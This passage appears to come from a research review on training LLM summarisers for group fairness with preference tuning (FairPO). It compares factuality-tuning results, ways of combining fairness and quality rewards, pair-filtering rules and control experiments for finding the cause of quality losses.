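| Dataset | Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Win rate (%) |
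|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4 |
| XSUM | GPT-J 6B | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2 |
| XSUM | Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0 |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 94.2 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 47.2 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J 6B | 89.6 | 93.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 46.8 |
| TL;DR | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 93.5 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 43.4 |
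| TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 89.1 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 40.8 |

AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell in all eight cases. Ye and colleagues consider the loss in ROUGE acceptable, partly because human-written references sometimes contain invented details. The win rates are harder to dismiss because five of the eight are clearly below 50%, given a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points with 500 comparisons.

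The Llama and DeepSeek results are the most relevant to FairPO because these models had no earlier training on the reference summaries. Converted to the FairPO study's scale, their win rates are net losses of 13 to 22 points, whereas FairPO's net win rates were all positive. Preference tuning on a single goal can evidently make a judge prefer the summaries less often, even with light LoRA training, so FairPO's good results were not guaranteed.

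The summaries may have lost because they were less detailed. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini mostly cited the extra detail in the rival summaries as a strength. Ye and colleagues think their models learned to leave out details that might be wrong, which makes summaries safer but less informative. EC could encourage similar behaviour, since a sentence with little content favours no group. Ye and colleagues do not mention swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias may have affected the exact figures.

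A judge of overall quality may not be a good source of rewards either. Ye and colleagues also tested three models trained on general human preferences for TL;DR summaries. The models' AlignScores fell by 1.2 to 11.8 points after this training, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred their summaries to the factuality-tuned ones about 60% of the time. Adding such preferences to fairness training might protect fluency and informativeness at the expense of factuality.

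The study also reduced the effect of errors in individual metrics by training only on pairs where two metrics agreed on the better summary. Training on one metric sometimes lowered scores. In one setting, training with SummaC alone reduced DeepSeek's AlignScore on TL;DR from 89.1 to 85.6, while training with both metrics and the filter raised it to 90.9. Compared with using both metrics unfiltered, the filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings. A version of FairPO could similarly keep only pairs where two entailment models agree on which summary is fairer, which would make it harder for the summarisation model to exploit the errors of either one.

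### Combining group fairness with quality rewards

No published method appears to train a current large language model on a group-fairness measure and quality rewards together. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries of public opinion represented majority views better than minority views. It suggests fairness constraints as a remedy and proposes turning its specialised judge into a reward model. Olabisi's doctoral thesis, *Balancing Fairness and Quality in Automatic Text Summarization* (2026), also aims to summarise text from diverse groups fairly without losing quality, but its new method, ThreadSumm, is a multi-stage pipeline for summarising nested discussions.

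A developer who wanted to reward both quality and balance would first have to decide how to combine the scores. Lei and colleagues used a weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a poor score on one quality with a high score on another. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its reward on *hypervolume*, which for a single text is the product of the amounts by which its scores exceed a chosen minimum. A product favours even improvement. With a minimum of zero, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, while two scores of 0.6 give 0.36, although both pairs add up to 1.2. The method gave more balanced results for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency than a standard form of reinforcement learning. None of these rewards concerns groups of authors, but EC could in principle become another factor in the product if it were converted so that higher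 values are better.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a harmonic mean for a similar reason. Its reward combines how many of a document's topics the summary covers with how many of the summary's topics come from the document. Rewarding only one of these measures improved it but worsened the other. The method then averages the reward over all documents, which gives larger groups more weight. If a summary scores 0.6 for each of six favourable reviews and 0.2 for each of two critical ones, the average is 0.5, the same as for a summary that scores 0.5 for every review. Averaging within each group first would give 0.4 and 0.5, so the balanced summary would earn the higher reward.

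Researchers can also account for quality when they select preference pairs. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) ranks clinical summaries by how well the patient's records support them, and adds a capped bonus for coverage. Without the bonus, a very short summary could win because it contains little that could be wrong. The same bonus would stop an empty summary from winning on EC.

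A stricter rule would keep a pair only if the fairer summary also scores at least as well on a quality metric. In the kettle example, this would exclude the pair in which the fairer summary captures 15 mentions and the less fair one captures 18. It would keep a pair in which the fairer summary replaces an empty remark with one of the faults, because that improves both fairness and relevance. Training on such pairs could bring a model up to the frontier, but it would not teach the model to give up relevance for balance once there. Whether that is a drawback depends on how unbalanced the model's summaries still are at that point.

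### Finding the cause of a quality loss

These experiments differ in how much they can reveal about why quality fell.

| Study | Main comparison | What it can show about a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Before and after fairness tuning | Whether the whole procedure reduced quality, but not which part did |
| Lei and colleagues | With and without the quality rewards | Whether quality rewards prevent a loss, and how much balance they cost |
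| Ri and colleagues | Selection alone and selection followed by DPO | Whether training adds errors that selection does not |
| Ye and colleagues | Different metrics for labelling similar pairs | Whether a loss of factuality comes from unreliable labels |

Lei and colleagues' ablation is the most informative about a trade-off because changing the rewards gave different combinations of balance and ROUGE from the same starting model. The FairPO study includes a partial equivalent, plain DPO and OPTune, which change the pairs or the weights. But every tuned model in that study learned from pairs ranked by EC, so the study has no model tuned without a fairness goal for comparison.

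Preference tuning could make summaries blander whatever the preference is about. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that sentiment varied 25% to 30% less across summaries after DPO on human preferences, and 30% to 40% less after an older form of reinforcement learning. Three annotators who checked 50 pairs of summaries also found the results of reinforcement learning more neutral. The drop in variation did not lower ROUGE-L, which rose slightly in the DPO runs, from 36.1 to 36.7. If tuning in general has this effect, then the tuning, rather than the EC labels, could explain some of FairPO's gain in fairness and any loss of specific detail.

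Two controls that require little compute would separate these explanations. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining* includes a model trained only on the chosen summaries. If that model keeps its quality and the DPO version loses some, the loss comes from training the model away from the rejected summaries. Another control would train on FairPO's pairs with randomly assigned labels to measure the effects of tuning without a consistent preference for fairness.

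Reversing the labels, so that a model is trained to prefer the less fair summary in each pair, would test more directly whether fairer summaries have to be less relevant. If they do, the model's summaries should become more relevant. If relevance falls with both the original and the reversed labels, the training procedure is the more likely cause.
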